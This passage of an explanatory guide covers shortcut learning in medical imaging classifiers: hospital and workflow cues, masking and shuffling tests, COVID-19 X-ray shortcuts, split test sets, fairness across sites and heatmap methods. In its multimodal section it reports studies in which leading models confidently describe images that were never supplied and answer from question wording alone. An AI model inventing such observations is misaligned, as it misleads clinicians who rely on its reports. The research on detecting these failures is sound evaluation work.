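The next check is to train a simple model on the list without any pixels. For the pooled pneumonia data, the simplest such model uses only the hospital's name and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one.

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, a share of 0.915, and 27,881 of the 138,648 images without it, a share of 0.201. Suppose someone draws one image with pneumonia and one without. The image with pneumonia has the higher score if it comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from NIH, which has a probability of 0.915 × 0.799, or 0.731. If both come from the same hospital, they tie. This has a probability of 0.252, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.126, or about 0.857. For any yes-or-no cue, a shorter formula gives the same result:

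AUC = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.861 for this model on their test images, which came from a fifth of the patients. The model had no access to the X-rays, yet it scored higher than the trained classifier did within either hospital. The calculation also explains how the classifier could reach 0.931 on the pooled images. In 73% of the pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Reporting the AUC separately for each hospital removes this advantage.

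Data from a single hospital system can have the same problem. Badgeley and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 779 of which showed a fracture. They built models from the image, from five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and from the workflow data.

| Information used | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
| Workflow data | 0.89 |
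| All three | 0.91 |

The workflow data predicted fractures better than the X-ray did, and adding the X-ray to the workflow data did not improve the predictions. Staff who suspect a fracture may mark the order as urgent or send the patient to a particular department, so the workflow data partly reflect their suspicion, much as antibiotic orders did in the sepsis model.

Developers should stop if a model trained only on metadata that are not evidence of the condition, such as the scanner or the order's priority, predicts the label about as well as they expect the finished classifier to. Both of these datasets would have failed this test. The test does not apply to legitimate risk factors, such as age for hip fractures. If the metadata model does only slightly better than chance, work can continue, but its score is a more informative baseline for the classifier than 0.5.

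### Predicting the hospital from the image

An image classifier can use a link between hospital and label only if the image reveals the hospital. Developers can test this by training a network to predict the hospital instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues trained such a network, and it correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). It was correct for 95.6% of those from Indiana, which had far fewer training images.

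The researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the corners, where technicians place the metal token that marks left or right, would therefore not have stopped a model from identifying the hospital. The researchers suggested that differences in scanning, processing or image compression could leave traces throughout the image.

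They then tested whether the disease rates at the two hospitals affected what a classifier learned. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The hospital-only column in the table below applies the formula above to these rates.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Classifier's AUC, same hospitals | Classifier's AUC, Indiana |
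|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the classifiers did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals they were trained on. Unequal rates raised their scores at those hospitals without a matching improvement at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the classifiers used the hospital as a cue, since the researchers changed little besides the rates. It is less certain that unequal rates also made the classifiers worse at Indiana, because the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

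Similar hospital signatures appear in pathology, where laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue. Many developers start with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developers train a small classifier on the embeddings. Kömen, Dippel and Marienwald (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that the embeddings still contained distinct hospital signatures after software had evened out the stain colours. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten foundation models by looking at which images had similar embeddings. In nine of them, the hospital influenced this similarity more than the type of cancer did.

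A larger comparison, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; final version June 2026), covered 20 foundation models and tissue from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in every model. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

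*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these signatures affect diagnoses. The study used slides from two hospitals at a time and strengthened the link between hospital and label in five steps, from none to the maximum. The test slides had no such link. Performance generally fell as the link grew stronger, although two foundation models trained on text as well as images largely maintained their performance on one breast cancer dataset. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences did not reliably help, and it lowered the summary score in 34 of 48 set-ups.

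Developers need to stop only when an image reveals the hospital and the hospital also predicts the label. Networks can identify the hospital so often that developers who stopped for that alone would rarely train anything. When both conditions hold, developers can equalise the disease rates across hospitals, as in the middle row of the table above, or collect more data. The same test works for scanners, departments and dates.

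### Race, diet and other hidden attributes

Networks can also recover facts that no radiologist would expect to find in an image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which human experts generally cannot do. The AUC on data from other institutions was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

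The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for why race could be predicted from the images. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Race was still predictable from chest X-rays filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable, and usually from only a ninth of the picture. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, the predictions were better than chance.

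Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, offer a partial counterargument based on heart ultrasound videos. Their networks predicted age and sex well but race only modestly. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on how closely race was tied to age or sex in the training data, which suggests that the networks predicted race largely through other attributes. That may not be true of X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues found little difference in performance between age groups or between men and women. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

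Whether race is linked to the label matters more to a developer than how a network recovers race. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group, the labels will contain that pattern, and the classifier may be able to reproduce it from the image even if race is removed from the metadata.

In a study of more than 25,000 knee X-rays, networks predicted whether patients avoided refried beans with 63% accuracy and whether they avoided beer with 73%, according to ZME Science. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each, but a knee X-ray should not reveal either. The networks probably relied on other attributes linked to diet, since they could identify the clinic with 98.2% accuracy and the patient's race with 92.1%. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that when the researchers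 prevented a model from learning one such attribute, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

Developers could use the same method as an easy warning test. If a network can predict something that the anatomy should not show, the dataset probably contains cues that nobody has listed.

### Masking the relevant anatomy

The last check before training the real classifier is to hide the part of the image that shows the disease and train a model on what is left. If the model still does well, something outside that area gives away the label. Unlike the earlier checks, this one does not require developers to guess what the cue is.

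Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They used the complete images, images with the lungs removed, images with only the lungs, and two more versions that removed or kept a rectangle around the lungs, because cutting along the lungs' outline leaves their shape visible. Even with the rectangle blacked out, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia.

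A network trained on complete images detected effusion with an AUC of 0.86 on images without lungs, but 0.47, no better than chance, on images with only the lungs. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fluid collects around the lungs and cutting along their outline may remove it. The AUC rose to 0.91 when the researchers kept the full rectangle.

On complete images from CXR14, networks trained on images with the rectangle around the lungs removed had AUCs of only 0.52–0.58 across five conditions. This fits the idea that they had learned cues specific to PadChest. But these networks had never been given a complete image before, which alone could have lowered their AUCs. Networks trained on complete images also did much worse on CXR14 than on PadChest.

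Masking can fail to reveal a cue that lies inside the relevant anatomy. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden and 0.78 with only the disc visible, so the dataset seemed sound. But the AUC changed when they enlarged the mask for only the healthy or only the glaucoma images, and in one version it reached 1.0 with the smallest enlargement. The networks were therefore sensitive to the apparent size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself and varies between populations.

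Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, removed texture rather than anatomy in 990 brain scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people. They converted the scans to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which erased the contrast between grey and white matter. They ran each version with and without skull-stripping, a common preparation step in which software removes everything but the brain.

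| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy after skull-stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

After skull-stripping, accuracy hardly depended on texture, and heatmaps highlighted the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on the brain's volume and shape, including features that skull-stripping had introduced, and called this a Clever Hans effect. That label is only partly convincing, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its volume and shape are real evidence of the disease. Skull-stripping may also have helped by removing irrelevant material. The experiment shows that the networks did not need texture, but it does not show that the edge created by the software misled them.

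Before masking, developers should ask a clinician which areas could show the disease, including indirect signs, and cover all of them with a simple shape. If the model still does clearly better than chance, they should stop until they can explain why. Bones outside the masked area might reveal a patient's age, for example, which could account for a slightly raised AUC. An AUC of 0.85 for detecting fluid around the lungs would be harder to explain when the lungs are masked.

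### Whether the classifier uses the cue

A disease classifier may not use a cue, such as the hospital or the patient's race, even if another network can be trained to detect it. That network is trained specifically to find the cue, while the cue is useful to the disease classifier only if it helps predict the label. Failing to detect a cue also does not prove that it is absent, because a larger network or more data might reveal it.

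To test their hip fracture classifier, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and chose a similar number of non-fracture images in four ways, making the two groups progressively more alike.

| How they chose the non-fracture images | AUC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
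| Matched on patient traits and workflow data | 0.52 |

Once both groups had similar patients and workflow data, the classifier did no better than chance. It had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures. One reason may be that the researchers shrank the images to 299 × 299 pixels and had only 572 fractures to train on. They also reanalysed another team's hip fracture classifier, which used sharper images cropped to the joint. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching the groups. Two classifiers for the same task can therefore differ in whether they depend on such cues, and checking the data alone would not reveal which one does.

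The first classifier looked sound when the data were matched on age and sex, the obvious choices. The researchers could discover its reliance on other cues only because they had recorded many more variables. The second classifier passed a test with fewer variables, so it could still rely on something nobody recorded.

The Alzheimer's study has this weakness too. Tinauer and colleagues matched patients and healthy people on age and sex but not on scanning site. Before matching, 31 of the 34 scans from one site were of patients, and several other sites had supplied scans from only one group. Some of the networks' accuracy could therefore come from recognising the site, and the researchers did not test for this.

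## Testing on cases where the cue and the condition come apart

Checks on the data can show which cues a classifier could use. To find out whether it uses them, developers have to run the trained classifier on cases where the cue does not match the condition. For a yes-or-no cue such as a chest drain, the test images fall into four groups, according to whether the drain is present and whether the patient has the condition.

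| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | Cue and condition agree | Cue points to a false alarm |
| No drain visible | Cue points to a miss | Cue and condition agree |

A classifier that relies only on the drain is right except when the drain or the condition is present without the other. Ordinary test sets contain relatively few such images. Developers can choose from four more thorough kinds of test.

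| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Whether performance holds at another institution | Why it fell, or whether a good result depends on a shortcut that works at both sites |
| Test set split by cue | How much worse the classifier does on patients without the cue | Whether the missing cue is to blame, or those cases are simply harder |
| Edited images that add, remove or swap a cue | Whether the output depends on that cue | How many real patients this affects, or whether the classifier uses other cues |
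| Stress tests of image quality | How outputs change with blur, noise, compression or resizing | Whether the change removed a shortcut or real evidence |

Developers can run external validation without guessing what the cue is, so it can reveal problems that nobody suspected. The other tests produce clearer results, but only about the cue or image change that developers chose to examine.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

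Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned. They built two datasets.

| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
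| Dataset I | 408, mostly from figures in publications and from websites | 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center |
| Dataset II | 1,596 from several hospitals in one region of Spain | 96,270 from one hospital in the same region |

Dataset I copied the design of the published models. All its positive images came from one source and all its negative images from another, so any difference between the sources, however irrelevant, separated the two classes perfectly. Dataset II looked safer because its images came from a single region, but its positive and negative images dated from different periods.

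The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own held-out images and poorly on Dataset I, so collecting the images in one region had not solved the problem.

The researchers tested several other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's complexity was not the cause. Published figures probably show unusually clear cases, whereas some patients in Dataset II had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs of the disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

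The researchers then looked for the cues. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers that show left and right. The researchers also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but often altered the markers and the image borders too.

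Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. When they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's log odds for COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. The rise multiplied the odds by e<sup>13.85</sup>, or about a million. In the positive images, the patients' shoulders tended to be at the top edge. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700.

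An edit can change a model's output just by disturbing the image, so DeGrave and colleagues made 1,000 random edits of the same size as a control for each test. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and their reported p-values imply that only four raised the negative image's score more. This is strong evidence that the model relied on the markers in these images, but weaker evidence about other patients, because each result came from a single image or pair of images.

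### Shortcuts that survive external validation

The performance that remained at the new hospitals may not have come from detecting COVID-19 either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images, and the difference was similar in both datasets. A classifier that relies on such a cue can pass external validation.

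For example, suppose that two hospitals both take bedside X-rays of 80% of their COVID-19 patients and 30% of their other patients. A classifier that detects only whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside has an AUC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.75 at each hospital, by the formula for a yes-or-no cue. External validation would show no drop in AUC, and a developer might take this as proof that the classifier had learned to recognise the disease.

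The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That estimate is partly an inference, because they showed that some cues were available at both sites but did not measure how much each one contributed to the external result.

The same uncertainty affects more recent results. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies of CT and MRI models, published since 2022, that reported both internal and external results. Only six qualified. In the four that reported both internal and external AUCs, the median drop was about 0.03. In a study of neck fractures, sensitivity hardly changed (85% and 86%), but specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients. The external test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 70% figure is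 imprecise.

A drop of 0.03 is much smaller than the one for the COVID-19 models, and the models in these six studies may well be better. But six studies are too few to represent the field, and researchers may be more likely to publish good external results. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

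### Estimating the drop without external data

Many developers have no data from other hospitals. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate external performance from the original dataset alone. Developers train a second model on scrambled data, for example X-rays whose pixels they have shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys all anatomy but keeps the overall mix of bright and dark pixels, which often differs between scanners. If the second model still predicts the label, it must be using that mix. The estimate subtracts the second model's advantage over chance from the original result:

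estimated AUC = original AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

The table shows six of the 11 comparisons. The estimates sometimes differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Data | Original AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Measured external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert to NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
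| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the original AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate was no better than the original AUC in three of the 11 comparisons, and for the heart tracings it was off by 0.18. One likely reason is that shuffling a tracing preserves its range of voltages, which is real evidence of a thickened heart muscle, so the formula subtracts the contribution of valid evidence.

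The method also misses cues that have a shape, such as chest drains and text markers, because shuffling the pixels destroys them along with the lungs. It could therefore give a reassuring estimate for a classifier that relied entirely on drains. A high AUC on shuffled data is a good reason to distrust a dataset, but even when the AUC is low, the classifier still needs to be tested at another hospital.

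### Splitting the test set by cue

If developers suspect a particular cue, they can label it in the test set and report results with and without it, as in the earlier comparisons of X-rays with and without chest drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) did this for MedCLIP, a newer model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They trained a simple pneumothorax classifier on MedCLIP's features. On CXR14 images, its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The classifier was also overconfident, meaning its stated probabilities were too extreme.

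The gap of 0.028 is far smaller than those found for older classifiers, but the comparisons may not be equivalent. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues varied only the share of positive images with drains, while Pedersen and colleagues also labelled drains in the negative images. If each group's AUC compares only images with the same drain status, a classifier that used only the drain would score 0.5 in both groups. Scores above 0.8 would then suggest that MedCLIP's features contain evidence of a collapsed lung other than the drain.

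This conclusion depends on the drain labels, which another network had generated for the negative images. The labels mark a drain in 46% of those images, which seems high. The researchers also looked at five images that stood out and found that three had a drain the labels had missed. Pedersen and colleagues report that in earlier tests, six models of the same general type did better on images with drains. It is therefore too early to say that newer models have overcome the problem.

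A more direct test would report sensitivity for collapsed lungs without a drain and specificity for images with a drain but no collapsed lung, both at the cutoff the clinic will use. The drain is a misleading cue in these two groups. Averaging their results with those from the other groups hides how much the classifier relies on the drain.

### How many cases a split test needs

Test sets often contain too few cases without the cue. In another part of the MedCLIP study, only four of the pneumothorax images came from one of the two makes of scanner, so the result for that scanner meant very little. Developers can work out in advance how many positive cases they need. If the expected sensitivity is p and they want a 95% confidence interval of ±d, the usual approximation is:

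n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 0.05, developers need 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246, positives without the cue. If 20% of positives lack the cue, as in the CXR14 test set, they need about 246 / 0.20 = 1,230 positives. If 3% of X-rays show the condition, they would have to collect about 41,000.

Searching for specific kinds of patients is more efficient than collecting images at random. To find images of a collapsed lung without a chest drain, a hospital could look for the first X-ray of each patient who arrived at the emergency department with the condition. These patients may differ from others in more ways than lacking a drain, so developers should also record how large and how visible each collapse is.

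The formula applies to a single estimate of sensitivity. Showing that sensitivity is lower without the cue than with it usually takes more cases, because both estimates are uncertain.

### Finding subsets that nobody has labelled

Splitting a test set by a cue works only if someone has thought of that cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to find hidden subsets: experts can label subclasses in advance, a reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, or software can group similar cases.

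To try the labelling approach, a radiologist divided 643 hip fractures by location and appearance. The classifier had an AUC of 0.994, close to perfect.

| Fractures | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Pertrochanteric (just below the neck) | 319 | 0.997 |

The classifier missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases. By the formula above, the margin of error is about ±0.10 for subtle fractures and ±0.06 for cervical ones. Both sensitivities were still significantly lower than the overall sensitivity. However, labelling every subclass takes a lot of expert time and cannot reveal a subclass the experts did not think of.

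Auditing the errors takes less work because the reviewer labels only the groups that look suspicious. This is how a radiologist discovered the problem with chest drains. But the method depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern, which is difficult if the subset is rare. A dangerous type of fracture might appear only twice in a test set, and nobody would see a pattern in two errors.

For the automatic approach, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped test images by the features in the classifier's last layer and compared groups with high and low error rates. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group. A reviewer comparing the groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where similar proportions of the two groups showed metal hardware (29% and 26%).

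*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more developed version that forms groups from the classifier's predictions and features from a separate, general-purpose image model, without metadata or diagnostic labels. In one experiment, the researchers added artificial hospital tags and bright lines to chest X-rays, mostly to positive ones, and treated the lines as a known cue and the tags as a hidden one. The automatic groups revealed the large performance gap that the tags caused, while splitting the test set by the known lines did not.

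On unaltered chest X-rays, the method found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. Splitting the X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with only 5% accuracy. This is less surprising given that the method groups cases partly by the classifier's prediction, so it may have collected benign lesions that the classifier had flagged as malignant. Cancer is so rare in this dataset that most flagged lesions would be false alarms.

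Groups found by software still need to be explained. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make them easier to interpret by predicting familiar attributes, such as age group, image quality and camera, from each image. Their method works on patients without metadata, but it needs a small set with metadata to correct its predictions. On retinal photographs, labelling 2% to 5% of the data brought most of the benefit. The groups matched the true value of the most important attribute 83% of the time for retinal photographs and 71% for chest X-rays.

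The approach by Li and colleagues can find only differences along the attributes on its list, while the one by Bissoto and colleagues can find unexpected groups that nobody can name, so using both seems sensible. *ShortKit-ML*, a software toolkit for medical imaging, includes several methods from these lines of research.

### Stress tests of image quality

In a stress test of image quality, developers blur, compress or resize the test images, or add noise, and record how the outputs change. The factory inspection experiment with a different resizing program was a test of this kind. These tests are inexpensive because they need no new patients or labels.

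Tests that alter images can be hard to interpret. Blurring an X-ray may remove a scanner's noise pattern, but it may also remove the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. If sensitivity falls, the developers know only that the classifier needed some fine detail. They can narrow this down by having radiologists read the altered images. If the radiologists can still see the condition but the classifier misses it, the drop is less likely to be due to a loss of real evidence.

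Developers also have to decide which changes to test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) offers some guidance. The researchers grouped X-rays by how much of each image consisted of coarse shapes and how much of fine detail, without using any metadata. AUC varied up to almost twice as much between these groups as between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of labels.

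Some of the groups may correspond to hospitals, since the researchers had pooled images from four datasets. But they also found weak groups within single datasets. AUC was often much lower on images with very unusual profiles than on the rest, although in a few cases it was higher. Developers could use such groups to choose realistic levels of blur and noise for a stress test.

### Reliance on age, sex and race

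Age is a difficult cue to test because it can be both a real risk factor and a shortcut. Networks trained to detect disease also tend to learn the patient's age, whether or not they use it to make their predictions. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues therefore varied how much information about age a network contained and measured whether its errors changed (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, 2023).

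The researchers gave the disease classifier a second output that predicted age. During training, they could reward or penalise the network for keeping information about age. They trained 125 versions of the classifier, five at each of 25 settings. For each version, they measured how accurately a simple model could predict age from the classifier's internal features, and how strongly the classifier's error rates depended on the patient's age. They took it as a sign of a shortcut if versions with less information about age also had more equal error rates across ages.

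They tried this on effusion (fluid around the lungs), using the CXR14 X-rays. They also made one training set where patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than those without, and another where the ages were about equal. In the table, a negative correlation means that removing information about age made the errors more equal.

| Training data | Correlation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
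| Original | −0.22 | Weak sign of a shortcut |
| Age gap of 11.2 years | −0.67 | Strong sign of a shortcut |
| Ages balanced | 0.12 | No significant sign |

Versions of the network with about the same amount of information about age could behave very differently. By the researchers' measure, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age with balanced training data and by 47% per decade with training data that had the age gap. Checking whether a network can predict age would have missed this difference. The same test, applied to race, found a shortcut in a classifier for enlarged hearts.

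A skin classifier gave a less clear result. It was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but the correlation with information about age was −0.18 and not statistically significant. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. However, they treated a similar correlation of −0.22 as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the two results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The test also does not measure how much harm a shortcut does, and it requires demographic data and enough patients in each group.

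In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether models with equal error rates across patient groups at one hospital keep them equal at others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Standard models had large gaps in error rates between groups. For enlarged hearts, the share of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Training methods that discourage demographic shortcuts could close this gap on the Boston data with little loss of AUC.

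Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but equality between groups was much less predictable. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. In five of them, the models with the most equal errors in Boston tended to have less equal errors elsewhere, and in three more the link was only weakly positive. In a separate example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays treated men and women equally there, but on the Boston images it classified sick women as healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than sick men.

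Choosing the model with the smallest gap in errors between groups on data from its training source is therefore not the best way to get equal errors on external data. Across 42 external comparisons, Yang and colleagues got more equal errors by choosing the model whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics. In both their study and one by Brown and colleagues, less demographic information went with more equal errors among models trained on the same data, at least when a shortcut was present. Brown and colleagues' finding that such information is a poor guide to unequal errors applies to comparisons between models trained on different datasets.

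### Multimodal models with the image missing or altered

Large multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in words. When such a model answers a yes-or-no question about a finding, it acts as a classifier, and the wording of the question can itself be a cue. The easiest way to test for this is to ask the question without the image.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models with and without the image on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without it. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image. Without it, the tested models generally scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response to a missing image.

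*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that when no image was supplied, leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described one in more than 60% of cases on average. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. This figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep more than 60% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

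In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it did better than all the multimodal models in the comparison, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result is harder to explain by luck, and the questions must have contained patterns that predicted the answers.

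Testers can underestimate how much a model gets from the text if they tell it that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left out the image without comment.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, compares answers to the same questions with and without the image. In one comparison, removing the image changed whether the answer was correct for 16.3% of questions, although the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Developers should count the gains and losses separately instead of comparing two averages.

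Swapping the image is more informative than removing it, because the model still receives a real X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers replaced the image with another patient's, which had either the same label for that finding or the opposite one. A perfect system would keep all its correct answers when the label was the same and change all of them when it was the opposite.

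| System | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medical images, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Both were less accurate than a text-only model that never received the X-rays. The text-only model usually answered yes, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, higher than any of the multimodal models that used the image.

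The other three multimodal models used the image, but when the correct answer changed, they still gave their original answer in about half of the cases they had first answered correctly. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. These were open-weight models, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

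Swapping in an X-ray from a patient with the opposite label can show that a model uses something in the image, but the two X-rays may also differ in drains, markers or positioning. Editing out only the finding is a stricter test. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes such a test with images from 183 cases. When asked about a specific finding, nine comparison models still reported it in 38–54% of cases after it had been erased. These errors could come from the wording of the question, other cues in the image or traces left by the editing. Testers can separate these explanations by asking the same question about a blank image and about an image that never showed the finding.

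## Inspecting which features the classifier uses

Developers can split a test set by a cue, or edit the cue out of an image, only if they already suspect it. Inspecting the trained model can suggest cues they did not suspect. Developers can run explanation methods on thousands of existing images, and some of these methods examine features inside the network as well as pixels. But a convincing heatmap can misrepresent what a classifier relies on, for reasons that depend on the method.

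### Dividing a score among the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the heatmaps of the horse photographs, works back from the output score one layer at a time. Each pixel p receives a relevance R<sub>p</sub>, and the relevances add up to the score:

R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>d</sub> = f(x)

At each step, the method divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the rule as

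R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (z<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i′</sub> z<sub>i′j</sub>) R<sub>j</sub>

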